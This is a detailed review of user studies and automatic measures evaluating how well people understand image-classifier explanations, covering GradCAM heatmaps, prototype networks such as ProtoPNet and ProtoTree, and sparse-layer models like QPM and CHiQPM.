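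Selvaraju and colleagues show that GradCAM's weights correspond to the network's own when the network's last stage averages each feature's map and then takes a weighted sum. ResNet-50, which Kim and colleagues used with GradCAM, has such a last stage. Its heatmap, before GradCAM removes the negative values, therefore adds up to the logit in much the same way as BagNet's does. Yet people identified the model's choice far more often from GradCAM, which suggests that the form of the heatmap makes a difference. GradCAM's coarse grid produces a few broad patches of colour, which are probably easier to compare than BagNet's finer detail. But the underlying networks also differed, so the study can't show whether this is the reason. GradCAM's heatmap is also less precise about the evidence, because each cell of ResNet-50's grid can depend on pixels far outside it.

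People did worse on everyday objects from ImageNet. When the model was right, they picked the correct class 51.2% of the time with GradCAM and 38.4% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues repeated these studies showing the true label of each photo, in case people had been unsure which of several objects to consider. The scores fell slightly, to 49.2% and 34.8%. This may be because people who knew the label preferred heatmaps that covered the object neatly.

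A heatmap that falls on the bird doesn't reliably show that the model chose the correct species. In the CUB photos that the model classified correctly, the brightest point of the GradCAM heatmap lay on the bird 92% of the time for the predicted species and 74% for the runner-up. When the model was wrong, the brightest point for its mistaken choice was still on the bird in 83% of photos. Researchers often use such measurements to score heatmaps without involving people, but Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between these scores and how confident participants were in a prediction.

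### An easy tree with difficult tests

ProtoTree participants had only two yes-or-no decisions to make, but they chose the right species for 33.8% of photos. If the two decisions were independent and equally hard, participants got each one right about 58% of the time (0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34), compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

Participants understood decision trees in general. Before showing them ProtoTree, Kim and colleagues explained a three-node tree that sorts fruit and gave them two exercises, on which they scored 86.5%. In another version of the agreement task, participants looked for the first step of ProtoTree's path that they disagreed with, instead of rating every match. They judged 52.8% of predictions correctly, not significantly better than guessing. People therefore seem to have trouble deciding whether a prototype is present.

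The similarity ratings support this. For ProtoTree, the correlation between participants' ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Nauta and colleagues had noticed such mismatches in single examples, and Hoffmann and colleagues had created them deliberately for ProtoPNet by altering photos. Kim and colleagues found that the mismatch was general and occurred in unaltered photos.

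The evidence for ProtoPNet is weaker. Its scores are not comparable between photos, so Kim and colleagues used rank correlations, in which a negative value would indicate agreement. They found −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task, neither statistically significant. But the reported significance levels are consistent with correlations calculated from only about ten data points, which could easily miss a moderate relationship.

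Participants seemed to understand how to use the prototypes. In ProtoPNet's distinction task, they rated the similarity of prototypes from the species they chose at 2.9 out of 4 on average, compared with 2.1 for the species they rejected. They were choosing the class whose patches looked most like the photo, as the model does, but they judged similarity by eye and so could arrive at a different label from the model's.

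The comparison with the fruit tree is imperfect, because different fruits are easy to tell apart, whereas ProtoTree tends to group similar-looking birds together, so its last nodes may have to separate close relatives. Some participants may have been unable to see a small marking that was there. On the other hand, Nauta and colleagues found the prototypes near the top of the tree less clear than those near the bottom, so the shortened version probably left out some of the most confusing tests.

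### Most wrong predictions seem convincing

The table shows how many predictions participants accepted as correct in the agreement task.

| Explanation | Dataset | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | CUB | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | CUB | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | CUB | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | CUB | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| GradCAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
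| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions in every study. GradCAM had the best score in the distinction task but was among the worst here. On CUB, people shown GradCAM heatmaps accepted correct predictions only five percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with almost 20 points for ProtoPNet. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues scaled the colours of each heatmap separately in this task, so one with weak evidence could look as bright as one with strong evidence. Viewers can pick out the strongest of four heatmaps on a common scale, but they can't make that comparison when they see only one.

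Prototype explanations also include photos of the predicted species, which heatmaps lack. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the heatmap studies with three example photos of the predicted class. The photos helped people recognise correct predictions much more than they helped them spot errors. With GradCAM on CUB, acceptance of correct predictions rose from 72.4% to 83.2%, while acceptance of wrong ones fell only from 67.2% to 63.2%. A mistaken label usually belongs to a similar bird, so photos of that bird can make the mistake look reasonable.

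Kim and colleagues attribute the results to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a claim one has already heard. Every group in HIVE saw explanations, so the study cannot show how much of the effect comes from them. Someone who assumes that classifiers are usually right would accept most predictions even without an explanation. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) compared responses with and without explanations. Participants were rather confident in the model's correct outputs either way, but their confidence in its errors tended to rise as they saw more explanation. This supports Kim and colleagues' interpretation, although the effect was only a tendency and the kind of task was different.

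Later classifiers have not solved the problem. *InfoDisent* (Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor, 2024) repeated the agreement task, with 60 people per dataset, on a classifier that illustrates its features with patches of training photos. On CUB, participants accepted 80.7% of the correct predictions and 57.3% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 60.2% and 44.7%.

In *EPIC*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of question to test a method that adds prototypes to an already trained network without changing its predictions. On CUB, participants accepted 61.1% of correct predictions and 70.6% of wrong ones, so they would have done better by reversing their answers. Both papers list HIVE's results for ProtoPNet and GradCAM beside their own. The studies used different participants and photos, so small differences between their figures mean little, but people have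 continued to accept wrong predictions on CUB across several designs.

### Self-rated understanding and the price of an explanation

Participants rated their understanding of the method three times, on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 good. The average was 3.7 after the introduction, 3.8 after the task and 3.5 after they saw their scores. Nobody reported doing better than expected. One participant wrote, "I thought I had a good idea of the model", and was surprised to have done little better than guessing.

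People's ratings of their own understanding did not match their performance. In the distinction task, people who had just read about ProtoPNet rated their understanding 4.1, the highest rating for any method. Those who had read about GradCAM rated theirs 3.4 but then scored 17 points higher on the task. A description based on matching bird parts may feel familiar without helping people use the explanation.

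At the end of the study, Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over the one they had just used. On average, people wanted 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for identifying birds, 8.2 for an automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 for a self-driving car. Some said they would need a much better model if they could not check its reasoning, while one would switch for an improvement of 1%.

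These numbers may overstate how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. In the agreement study for BagNet on ImageNet, the least accurate model at 66.7%, people wanted an unexplained model to be 17.5 points more accurate before they would trust it in a car. For ProtoTree, which was 81.7% accurate, they wanted 5.1 points more. Adding the extra points to each model's own accuracy gives totals between about 83% and 91% in 18 of the 19 studies, so participants may have been thinking partly of how accurate any model should be for such a job. The answers are also hypothetical, since nobody had to choose a model and live with its mistakes.

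### Correct answers and understanding

People can do well on the distinction task by finding the correct species, without understanding the classifier. ProtoPNet's display includes the source photo of each prototype, so a participant could ignore the marked parts and choose the closest match to the new photo by comparing whole birds. In this task, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree participants saw only images the classifier got right, so we can't tell from their scores whether they recognised the bird or predicted the model's choice.

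Some later studies have the same ambiguity. Like HIVE, *LucidPPN* (Pach, Rymarczyk and colleagues, 2024) asked people to predict a model's choice, in this case between the model's two most probable species. Its classifier shows a prototype's colour separately from its shape and texture. People identified this classifier's choice 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for PIP-Net and 50% by chance. Both models had classified all the photos correctly, so participants may again have been recognising the bird. *Keeping Parts Honest* describes a pilot study that adapts both HIVE tasks and reports separately how often people chose the true species and how often they chose the model's prediction.

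The simplified displays make the results harder to interpret. A participant who saw ProtoPNet's similarity scores and weights could have done better, though perhaps only by copying the numbers. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that hiding the scores and dividing the prototypes by class doesn't match how such models decide. The ProtoTree display kept only two decisions, so the study didn't test whether a person could follow a path from top to bottom. The full path would probably be harder, because each additional step would be another chance to disagree with the model.

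The scores also varied widely between people. In GradCAM's distinction task, the standard deviation was 33 percentage points for correctly classified photos, so some participants did very well and others hardly better than chance. With 50 people per study, large differences such as GradCAM's lead over BagNet are more reliable than small ones. Only five participants saw each set of photos, and the methods explained different networks with different accuracies.

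Kim and colleagues released their code so that others could build on the design, and reported that the GradCAM distinction study had cost only $70. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) soon adapted the design in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* to ask how many named concepts people can handle. Studying the people who use a classifier takes more effort. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) studied users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Their knowledge of birds and of AI varied widely. Merlin did not provide the explanations the researchers wanted to study, so they showed users mock-ups. The participants had their own reasons for identifying birds, but the study could not test whether they could follow a working model's decisions, because the explanations were mock-ups.

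## Prototype networks tested one step at a time

In HIVE's main tasks, people judged an explanation as a whole, so a wrong answer could come from an unclear prototype, an unconvincing match or a mistake in weighing the evidence. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, by Omid Davoodi, Shayan Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Majid Komeili, tests these steps separately. Participants judged whether a prototype made sense on its own and whether it resembled the region the model matched with it. They also predicted the model's label. For most of the models they predicted the label correctly, but they found fewer than half of the matches similar.

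### Objections to HIVE

Davoodi and colleagues criticise HIVE for covering only two prototype networks, on one dataset. They also object to its rating scales, whose points may mean different things to different people, and to its rectangles, which can cover much more than the area the model matched. These objections are reasonable, but the one about ratings mainly weakens the finding that people and ProtoTree disagree about similarity. It does not affect the distinction task, in which people chose a species.

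Kim and colleagues scored participants by bird species, although nothing suggested that participants could tell the species apart. The researchers chose birds for that reason, to make people rely on the explanation. Participants' unfamiliarity with birds is a stronger objection to the ProtoTree results, because people may have missed small markings.

Davoodi and colleagues left ProtoTree out of their label test because its tree did not fit the design. They add that HIVE had already found the tree structure interpretable, but that finding applies only to trees in general. HIVE's participants did well with a simple tree for sorting fruit, but little better than guessing with ProtoTree itself. Neither study therefore shows that people can follow ProtoTree's decisions.

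### Six networks and a baseline

The study compares ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with four other descendants of ProtoPNet:

- TesNet trains the prototypes of each class to be orthogonal, so that their vectors point in unrelated directions and should capture different features. It also pushes the prototypes of different classes apart.
- Deformable ProtoPNet builds each prototype from several pieces that can shift relative to each other, so that it can still match a bird in a different pose.
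- SPARROW adds two terms to ProtoPNet's loss. One penalises prototypes that point in similar directions, and the other pulls prototypes closer to patches of the images.
- ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes, which reduces the number for CUB's 200 species to 202.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* sets out how the sharing works. Each class has a fixed number of slots, and each slot holds a probability for every prototype in the pool. During training, these probabilities concentrate until each slot has settled on one prototype. ProtoPool also changes how it scores a match:

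score = highest similarity in the photo − average similarity in the photo

Suppose a prototype has a similarity of 3.1 with the bird's face and 0.3 on average across the photo. Its score is 3.1 − 0.3 = 2.8. A second prototype also reaches 3.1 but averages 2.9, because it responds to almost everything in the photo, so it scores only 0.2. The formula is meant to favour prototypes that pick out one distinctive place instead of the background.

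Davoodi and colleagues added ACE as a baseline. This post-hoc method cuts photos into segments and groups those that a trained network represents similarly. It finds concepts but does not classify images.

All six classifiers used the same underlying network, ResNet-18, and were trained on CUB, on a dataset of 196 car models and on seven ImageNet classes of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. Each had to reach 70% accuracy, or 90% on the ImageNet classes, but ProtoPool reached only 49.5% on cars. Participants saw an outline around the area where the model's heatmap exceeded 70%, instead of a rectangle. The outline leaves out the extra area that a rectangle adds, but it will still be in the wrong place if the heatmap is.

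### Paired comparisons with "Both" and "None"

Davoodi and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers had to answer all seven questions of a qualification test correctly to take part. They then received batches of ten questions, including two check questions whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance. The researchers excluded anyone who failed these checks. This screening keeps out careless workers, but it probably also favours people who share the researchers' idea of a good patch.

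In the prototype test, participants saw patches from two methods and picked the better one. The instructions defined a good patch as one that contains identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. In the similarity test, they saw two pairs of pictures, each with a prototype and the region the model had matched with it, and picked the pair whose pictures were more alike. The researchers used the prototypes that counted most towards each classification, since a less important one might not be present in the photo.

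Such choices can rank the methods but not show whether any of them is good, because people had to pick one patch even when both were bad. Davoodi and colleagues therefore repeated both tests with new pictures and two more options, "Both" and "None". They counted how often people chose each method, either alone or through "Both". The prototype test used 1,304 pairs and the similarity test used 1,984. The table shows these results next to those of the label test.

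| Method | Acceptable prototypes | Similar matches | Labels predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | does not classify |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

### Sensible patches, unconvincing matches

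People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but only about half of SPARROW's. Davoodi and colleagues suggest that SPARROW's loss draws its prototypes towards patches that recur in many images, and that these patches are often background. They think Deformable ProtoPNet's patches are too small to show much, and that ProtoTree does well because it has so few prototypes that each must capture something distinctive. They did not test these explanations.

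People's judgements of a patch also depended on the patch shown beside it, so the percentages are not absolute. They accepted 75% of Deformable ProtoPNet's prototypes when the other patch came from SPARROW, but only 37% when it came from ACE. Each figure is based on fewer than 100 pairs, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance alone.

Every method did poorly on the similarity test. None of the newer networks, which were meant to improve on ProtoPNet, produced clearly more convincing matches. TesNet's rate was less than three percentage points higher than ProtoPNet's, and when people chose directly between the two, they preferred ProtoPNet's match 50.4% of the time. HIVE found statistically weak evidence that people and ProtoPNet judge similarity differently. The evidence in this study is much stronger and extends to six designs.

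Some of the rejected matches may have been partly right. The instructions were to select regions that were "visually and conceptually very similar", with a face and a pair of paws as an example of different regions. They did not cover cases in between, such as two wings with different patterns. This leaves much the same room for interpretation as the rating scales that Davoodi and colleagues criticised.

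### Predicting the label by adding up numbers

In the label test, participants saw a photo and the ten prototypes that matched it most strongly, each with its matched region. Davoodi and colleagues replaced the class names with numbers and showed each prototype's class number beside it. They also showed a relative confidence, which was 100% for the strongest prototype and proportionally less for the others. Participants then guessed which numbered class the model had chosen.

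They did not need the pictures to do this. The table shows the first five rows of an invented explanation.

| Prototype | Class number | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 100% |
| 2 | 17 | 94% |
| 3 | 85 | 90% |
| 4 | 17 | 81% |
| 5 | 42 | 77% |

Class 17 appears most often and its confidences add up to 275, compared with 90 for class 85 and 77 for class 42. The answer is almost certainly 17, whether the patches show wings, branches or nothing recognisable. Participants were told that the model would choose according to how similar and how frequent the prototypes were, and they earned a reward only if they did well enough above chance. Many of them probably just counted the prototypes for each class.

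The 96.0% result for ProtoPNet therefore shows that people can apply the rule in the model's last stage when they have the scores, but not that they understand why the model rates two patches as similar. HIVE's participants, who saw ProtoPNet's patches without any scores, chose the right species for 54.5% of the photos. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that the higher result was mostly due to the scores. Showing the scores is faithful to how the model decides, as Davoodi and colleagues wanted, but it makes the test a poor measure of whether the pictures explain anything.

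Davoodi and colleagues also left difficult decisions out of the test by dropping any photo that the model would label differently using only its ten strongest prototypes. On CUB, ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet chose the same label for most photos with only those ten. This supports the view that ten prototypes are usually a fair summary of a ProtoPNet decision, even though it takes hundreds to guarantee a label.

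Only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions stayed the same when it used ten prototypes, and 39% when it used 100 of its 202. Its score of 48.8% therefore comes from the photos that were easiest to explain. Many of these may have come from the ImageNet classes, for which it had only 12 prototypes, so ten were nearly the whole model. Even on these photos, counting was harder than for the other networks, because ProtoPool's prototypes belong to several classes and each came with three class numbers instead of one.

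### How weak steps compound

A person who wants to follow a decision from the image to the label needs all three steps to work. For ProtoPNet, multiplying the rates gives:

0.655 × 0.404 × 0.960 ≈ 0.25

By this estimate, the prototype makes sense, the match looks right and the person predicts the label in only about a quarter of cases. For TesNet, the share is about 38%.

The multiplication assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, which nobody has tested. If sensible prototypes produce more convincing matches, as they may well do, the result would be higher. With the same three rates, the true figure for ProtoPNet could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%, depending on how often the steps succeed together. The upper limit is 40% because people found only 40% of the matches similar. The rates also come from separate tests with different pictures, and the label test excluded some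 photos, so even a correct calculation wouldn't describe any actual group of participants.

### Accurate models whose prototypes look wrong

While preparing the study, Davoodi and colleagues noticed that some models classified well with a single prototype per class. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven ImageNet classes with only seven prototypes. But the prototypes looked very different from the regions the model matched to them.

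This is possible because the model only has to rank the classes. Suppose a photo of a fox has a similarity of 0.30 with the fox prototype, 0.25 with the wolf prototype and less than 0.20 with the other five. All these values are low, and a person might see no resemblance to any of the prototypes, but the label is still correct because the fox has the highest score. In this case, "this looks like that" means only that the photo is slightly more similar to the fox prototype than to the others.

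Adding prototypes makes a photo more likely to have a close match, but it also makes the whole model harder to understand. A person could perhaps remember seven prototypes, but not 100. Davoodi and colleagues point out that beyond this limit there is little difference between 100 prototypes and 1,000, so a designer might as well add more to get better matches. However, the gains shrink because networks tend to learn near-duplicates. Davoodi and colleagues recommend tracking how many distinct prototypes a model has and using tests like theirs to choose the number.

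They also advise users to look at all the top prototypes, since a poor match may appear among several good ones. This may help with some photos, but the similarity test already used the prototypes that counted most, and the study has no evidence that the rest are more convincing.

### Measuring prototypes without people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, and their results depend on who takes part. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) proposed two automatic scores that use CUB's annotations of 15 body parts. For each prototype, they centre a 72-by-72-pixel box on the strongest match in every test photo of its species and record which parts fall inside. If the box contains the same part, such as the beak, in at least 80% of the photos, the prototype counts as consistent.

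consistency score = consistent prototypes ÷ all prototypes

For the stability score, they add random noise to the photos and measure how often the box still contains exactly the same parts. The table shows their results with ResNet-34 as the underlying network, and how the same five designs ranked in Davoodi and colleagues' tests.

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Rank, acceptable prototypes | Rank, similar matches |
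|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 1 | 1 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 5 | 3 (tied) |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 4 | 5 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 3 | 2 |
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 2 | 3 (tied) |

TesNet ranks first on every measure, but the order of the other networks depends on the measure. ProtoTree has the lowest consistency, although people accepted almost nine in ten of its prototypes. These results are compatible because people saw one patch at a time, while the consistency score depends on where the prototype matches in other photos. ProtoTree's prototypes also don't belong to any single species, so a score based on photos of a prototype's own species does not suit them well.

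ProtoPNet's results are harder to reconcile, because its consistency was low but people rated its matches second best. The two studies used different underlying networks, and the consistency scores in the table are for birds alone, while Davoodi and colleagues' percentages also cover cars and the ImageNet animals. Five networks are too few to establish a correlation. For now, a high consistency score is weak evidence that people will find the matches convincing.

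There are reasons to expect a difference. The box covers about a tenth of the photo, so it can contain several parts of a small bird. A yellow throat and a black one count as the same part, even though a person might reject the match. Huang and colleagues also find the centre of the box by enlarging the model's coarse similarity map, but the enlarged map does not always show where the evidence came from.

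Automatic measures can also disagree with each other. *Personalized Interpretability* compares networks by purity, how often the most common body part appears among a prototype's strongest patches. ProtoPNet scores 0.44 and ProtoPool 0.35, the reverse of their order on consistency, although the underlying network was again different.

Researchers have nevertheless adopted such scores widely. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) uses consistency and stability to compare its method with earlier designs. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts them to FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds for which the exact positions of the beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings are known. The software library released with *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* includes 22 measures, 13 of them new.

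### Letting users split a prototype

A person who finds a prototype confusing can also help correct it. *Personalized Interpretability* tested this on PIP-Net with 54 participants, 18 for each of three datasets (birds, cars and pets). An algorithm selected the ten prototypes whose strongest patches fell into the most clearly separate groups. Participants decided whether each prototype mixed several things and, if they thought it did, sorted its patches into "Concept A", "Concept B" and "Something Else". The method then copied the prototype and trained the original on one concept and the copy on the other, while the rest of the network stayed fixed.

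Participants considered 92% of the selected prototypes for birds inconsistent, 86% for cars and 71% for pets. After the prototypes were split, they rated 88% of the results for birds as more consistent, 84% for cars and 80% for pets. The task took them six to ten minutes on average. In a separate test with automatic splitting, purity on CUB rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and accuracy stayed at 84.3%.

The ratings may be somewhat generous, because people were judging the results of their own sorting and knew which version was new. Two users sorted patches the same way 89% of the time for birds but only 50% for pets, so a split that makes sense to one user may not help another. Agreement may have been lower for pets because some pet prototypes mixed more than two concepts.

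### Later studies of single steps

In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) turned the similarity test into a task with a correct answer. Their method describes a photo with at most 16 concepts from a stock of 1,024 and assigns each location to exactly one of them. They showed 120 participants a prototype and a new photo with four marked regions, and asked which region matched the prototype. Participants chose correctly 69% of the time for DisParQ, compared with 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for CFM, a method whose concepts have names. Guessing would give 25%.

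This result is more encouraging than Davoodi and colleagues' results, but the question was easier. A participant who recognises a wheel can find the wheel among four regions, even if it looks nothing like the one in the prototype. The test shows that people can often tell which part a prototype stands for, but it does not show whether they would accept the match as evidence for a particular label.

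*ProDG* (2026) tests two of the steps together on a post-hoc method that generates prototypes. Participants rated how similar the prototypes were to a photo and then used them to classify images. They did much better than chance on ImageNet but less well on CUB, where the classes look more alike.

*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) adapted Davoodi and colleagues' design to electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Seven final-year medical students judged prototypes and matches for 20 cases with four diagnoses. One model had learned its prototypes from unlabelled recordings before linking them to diagnoses, and the other had learned them directly from diagnoses. The students accepted 91.4% of the first model's prototypes and 82.9% of its matches, compared with 66.4% and 67.9% for the second.

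The reported significance level is the lowest that the statistical test can give with seven participants, so every student favoured the same model on both questions. That model had the more convincing prototypes but was the less accurate of the two on this dataset. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, had found that more accurate prototype networks generally had higher consistency scores. Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels can select patterns that are useful for classification but are not clear examples of a diagnosis.

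The students, who had been trained to read these recordings, accepted far more matches than Davoodi and colleagues' online workers, who had no comparable training in birds. The students also saw only cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, so the study does not show whether they would have rejected a convincing match that led to a wrong diagnosis.

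## Classifiers with a few features per class

ProtoPNet's last stage has far too many weights for anyone to read. Other researchers leave out the prototypes, keep an ordinary deep network, and set most of the weights between its features and the classes to zero. ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features, so its last layer needs about two million weights for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With five features per class, only 5,000 of these weights remain. A person can then see every feature that counts towards a class, but still has to work out what each one responds to.

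### Removing weights from the last layer

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left a trained network's features unchanged and replaced only its last layer. They trained the new layer to minimise this sum, in which *w* stands for each weight:

error on the training images + λ × (α × sum of |w| + (1 − α)/2 × sum of w²)

The term after the plus sign, the elastic net penalty, increases the loss for every nonzero weight. After each training step, the procedure moves all weights towards zero by a fixed amount, and any weight smaller than that amount becomes exactly zero. If the amount is 0.1, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to about 0.40 and a weight of 0.06 becomes zero. A weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the error enough to offset the penalty it adds. The squared part of the penalty makes closely correlated features enter the layer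 together.

A large λ removes every weight, and smaller values remove fewer. Wong and colleagues fitted a layer for each of 100 values of λ and chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was at most 5% below the best. On ImageNet, layers with 20 to 30 features per class came close to the accuracy of the original "dense" layer, which uses all 2,048.

| Features in use | Accuracy, dense layer | Accuracy, sparse layer |
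|---|---|---|
| All | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| Only the ten with the largest weights | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| All except those ten | 55.2% | 10.8% |

The dense layer still works fairly well without its ten most important features, so a list of those ten would explain its decisions poorly. A list of the sparse layer's ten most important features covers nearly everything that layer uses.

### A test with hidden class names

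Wong and colleagues then tested whether the shorter layer helps people, using 100 ImageNet classes and workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They randomly picked five features that counted substantially towards one class and showed them to participants without naming the class. Each feature came with a computer-generated image of the pattern that activated it most strongly and a number from 0 to 100 giving its weight.

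Participants saw three photos below the features. Ranked by the model's probability for the hidden class, one photo was in the top 0.01% of all test photos, another was between the 98th and 99th percentiles, and the last was between the 90th and 95th. Participants chose the photo that best matched the patterns, and they were correct if they chose the one with the highest probability. Each type of layer had 1,000 tasks. Five people did each task, and the researchers combined their answers by a vote weighted by confidence.

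| Photo with the highest probability | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| It belonged to the hidden class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| It belonged to another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

People could often predict the sparse model's ranking, but with the dense layer they did no better overall than the 33.3% expected from guessing.

Participants mostly couldn't succeed just by knowing what the class looks like. Nothing on the screen mentioned quills, for example, so someone who knew what a quill looks like couldn't use that knowledge directly. They might have guessed the class from a feathery pattern and then looked for a quill, which may be why scores were higher when the correct photo belonged to the class. But the overall scores imply that in about three fifths of the tasks, the correct photo showed something else that activated the same features. People still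 found it in 57.3% of those tasks.

However, the task was easier than predicting a label. Participants compared three photos for a single class, and the researchers had chosen photos that were far apart in the model's ranking. The scores also measure the combined votes of small groups, which are probably more accurate than one person's answer. Five features were a reasonable sample of the sparse layer, which used 39 per class on average, but a tiny part of the dense layer's evidence. The experiment therefore shows that a few features represent a sparse layer better than a dense one, but not that people could follow all 39.

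The choice of network may also have helped. Wong and colleagues used one trained on deliberately perturbed images, because the patterns generated for ordinary networks are often hard to understand. With the sparse layer, the network's accuracy was only 57.7%.

They also examined the sparse model's errors. Setting a single feature to zero corrected the label for more than 30% of them. Other participants saw such photos with the strongest features of the wrong class and the true class, again without names. They found the wrong class's feature in 70.7% of the photos, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. They thought the wrong class's feature matched better than the true class's 60.1% of the time. A person can therefore understand why the model made a mistake and still find the mistake convincing, much as HIVE's participants accepted many wrong predictions.

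### PIP-Net's scoring sheet

PIP-Net, the prototype network without negative weights, can be read like a scoring sheet, since each prototype it finds in the photo adds points to the classes connected to that prototype. In the comparison in *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), PIP-Net used about 12 prototypes per class on CUB and was 82.0% accurate.

The sheet is short for each species, but it has 731 prototypes in total, more than three per species. A prototype can therefore specialise in a single species, and some prototypes got 99% of their activation from one class. The model might then classify a bird as a bronzed cowbird because it detects "the red eye of a bronzed cowbird", which nearly restates the label. A detector for red eyes in general would be more informative, since a person could look for red eyes in other birds.

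### Five shared features for every class

QPM limits both the total number of features and the number per class. It usually keeps 50 of the network's 2,048 features and connects exactly five to each class. On CUB, each feature therefore serves 20 species on average and cannot easily become a detector for just one. Fifty features allow more than two million different sets of five, enough for every species to have its own set.

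The weights are all 0 or 1, so a class's logit is simply the sum of its five features. To choose the features and connections, Norrenbrock and colleagues start from an ordinary trained network and maximise this total:

fit between classes and their features − similarity among the chosen features + preference for compact features

The fit is high when a feature tends to be strong in training photos of its class and weak in others. The similarity term discourages choosing two similar features, and the last term favours features that respond to a small area of the photo. The problem is a quadratic program because it multiplies yes-or-no choices in pairs. A connection counts only if the model both keeps the feature and connects it to the class, and the similarity penalty applies only if the model keeps both features.

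Finding the exact optimum would take too long, so the researchers simplify some of the constraints. In one test, three more days of computing improved the total by 0.5% but did not make the model more accurate. Once the connections are fixed, the researchers retrain the network so that its features adapt to their assigned classes. The table compares results for ResNet-50 on CUB photos cropped to the bird.

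| Model | Features per class (CUB) | Features in total (CUB) | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| Elastic net, original features | 5 on average | 809 | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |
| PIP-Net | 12 | 731 | 82.0% | 86.5% | not tested |
| QPM | 5 | 50 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |

Limiting each class to five features lowers ImageNet accuracy by 18 percentage points for the elastic net and by two for QPM. Much of the difference probably comes from QPM's second round of training, which adjusts the features, while the elastic net uses them unchanged.

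### Two cowbirds that differ in one feature

Some classes share four of their five features. Norrenbrock and colleagues give the example of the shiny cowbird and the bronzed cowbird, two similar blackish birds that QPM tells apart by the bronzed cowbird's red eye. The table illustrates this, but its values and the names of the other features are invented.

| Feature | Value in this photo | Bronzed cowbird | Shiny cowbird |
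|---|---|---|---|
| Dark wing | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Neck | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Beak | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tail | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Red eye | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dark eye | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Logit** | | **7.4** | **5.8** |

The shared features add 5.4 to both logits and cancel out. The choice between the two species depends on two features, red eye and dark eye, each of which only one species has. The difference of 1.6 is the red-eye value minus the dark-eye value, so a reader can explain the choice by looking only at the eye.

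A reader can also use the table to predict a mistake. If a leaf hides the eye and the red-eye value drops to 0.1, the logits become 5.5 and 5.8, and the label changes to shiny cowbird. Norrenbrock and colleagues show real errors of this kind. Their model distinguishes Rottweilers from Dobermans by the head, and it classified a Doberman as a Rottweiler when the head was out of view. Such errors are good evidence that the model behaves as its last layer suggests, but the researchers chose the examples themselves. The short explanation also covers only two classes. To see why the model rejected the other 198 species, a reader would have to compare their features as well.

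### CHiQPM: more pairs and groups of likely species

Pairs like the cowbirds are rare in QPM. In *CHiQPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) required at least 100 pairs of CUB species to share four of their five features. They found that ordinary training can then spoil the one feature that separates a pair. The shared features cannot correct a confusion between the two species, so in their example almost all of the training signal goes to the separating feature, which may start to respond to anything typical of its species instead of just the eye.

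They therefore added a loss term that rewards all five features of the correct class equally and discourages the others. On CUB, this brought the features closer to the human annotations and reduced the share of active features from 39.9% to 22.3%, while accuracy stayed at 85.3%. CHiQPM's accuracy is 91.9% on cars and 75.3% on ImageNet. On all three datasets, it is slightly more accurate than QPM.

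CHiQPM can also return a group of species when the evidence for a single one is weak. It ranks the features of the predicted species by their strength in the photo and finds the other species with the same strongest features. Requiring more features to match makes the group smaller.

| Strongest features that must match | Average number of species returned | True species included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 | 96.5% |
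| 2 | 4.4 | 93.8% |
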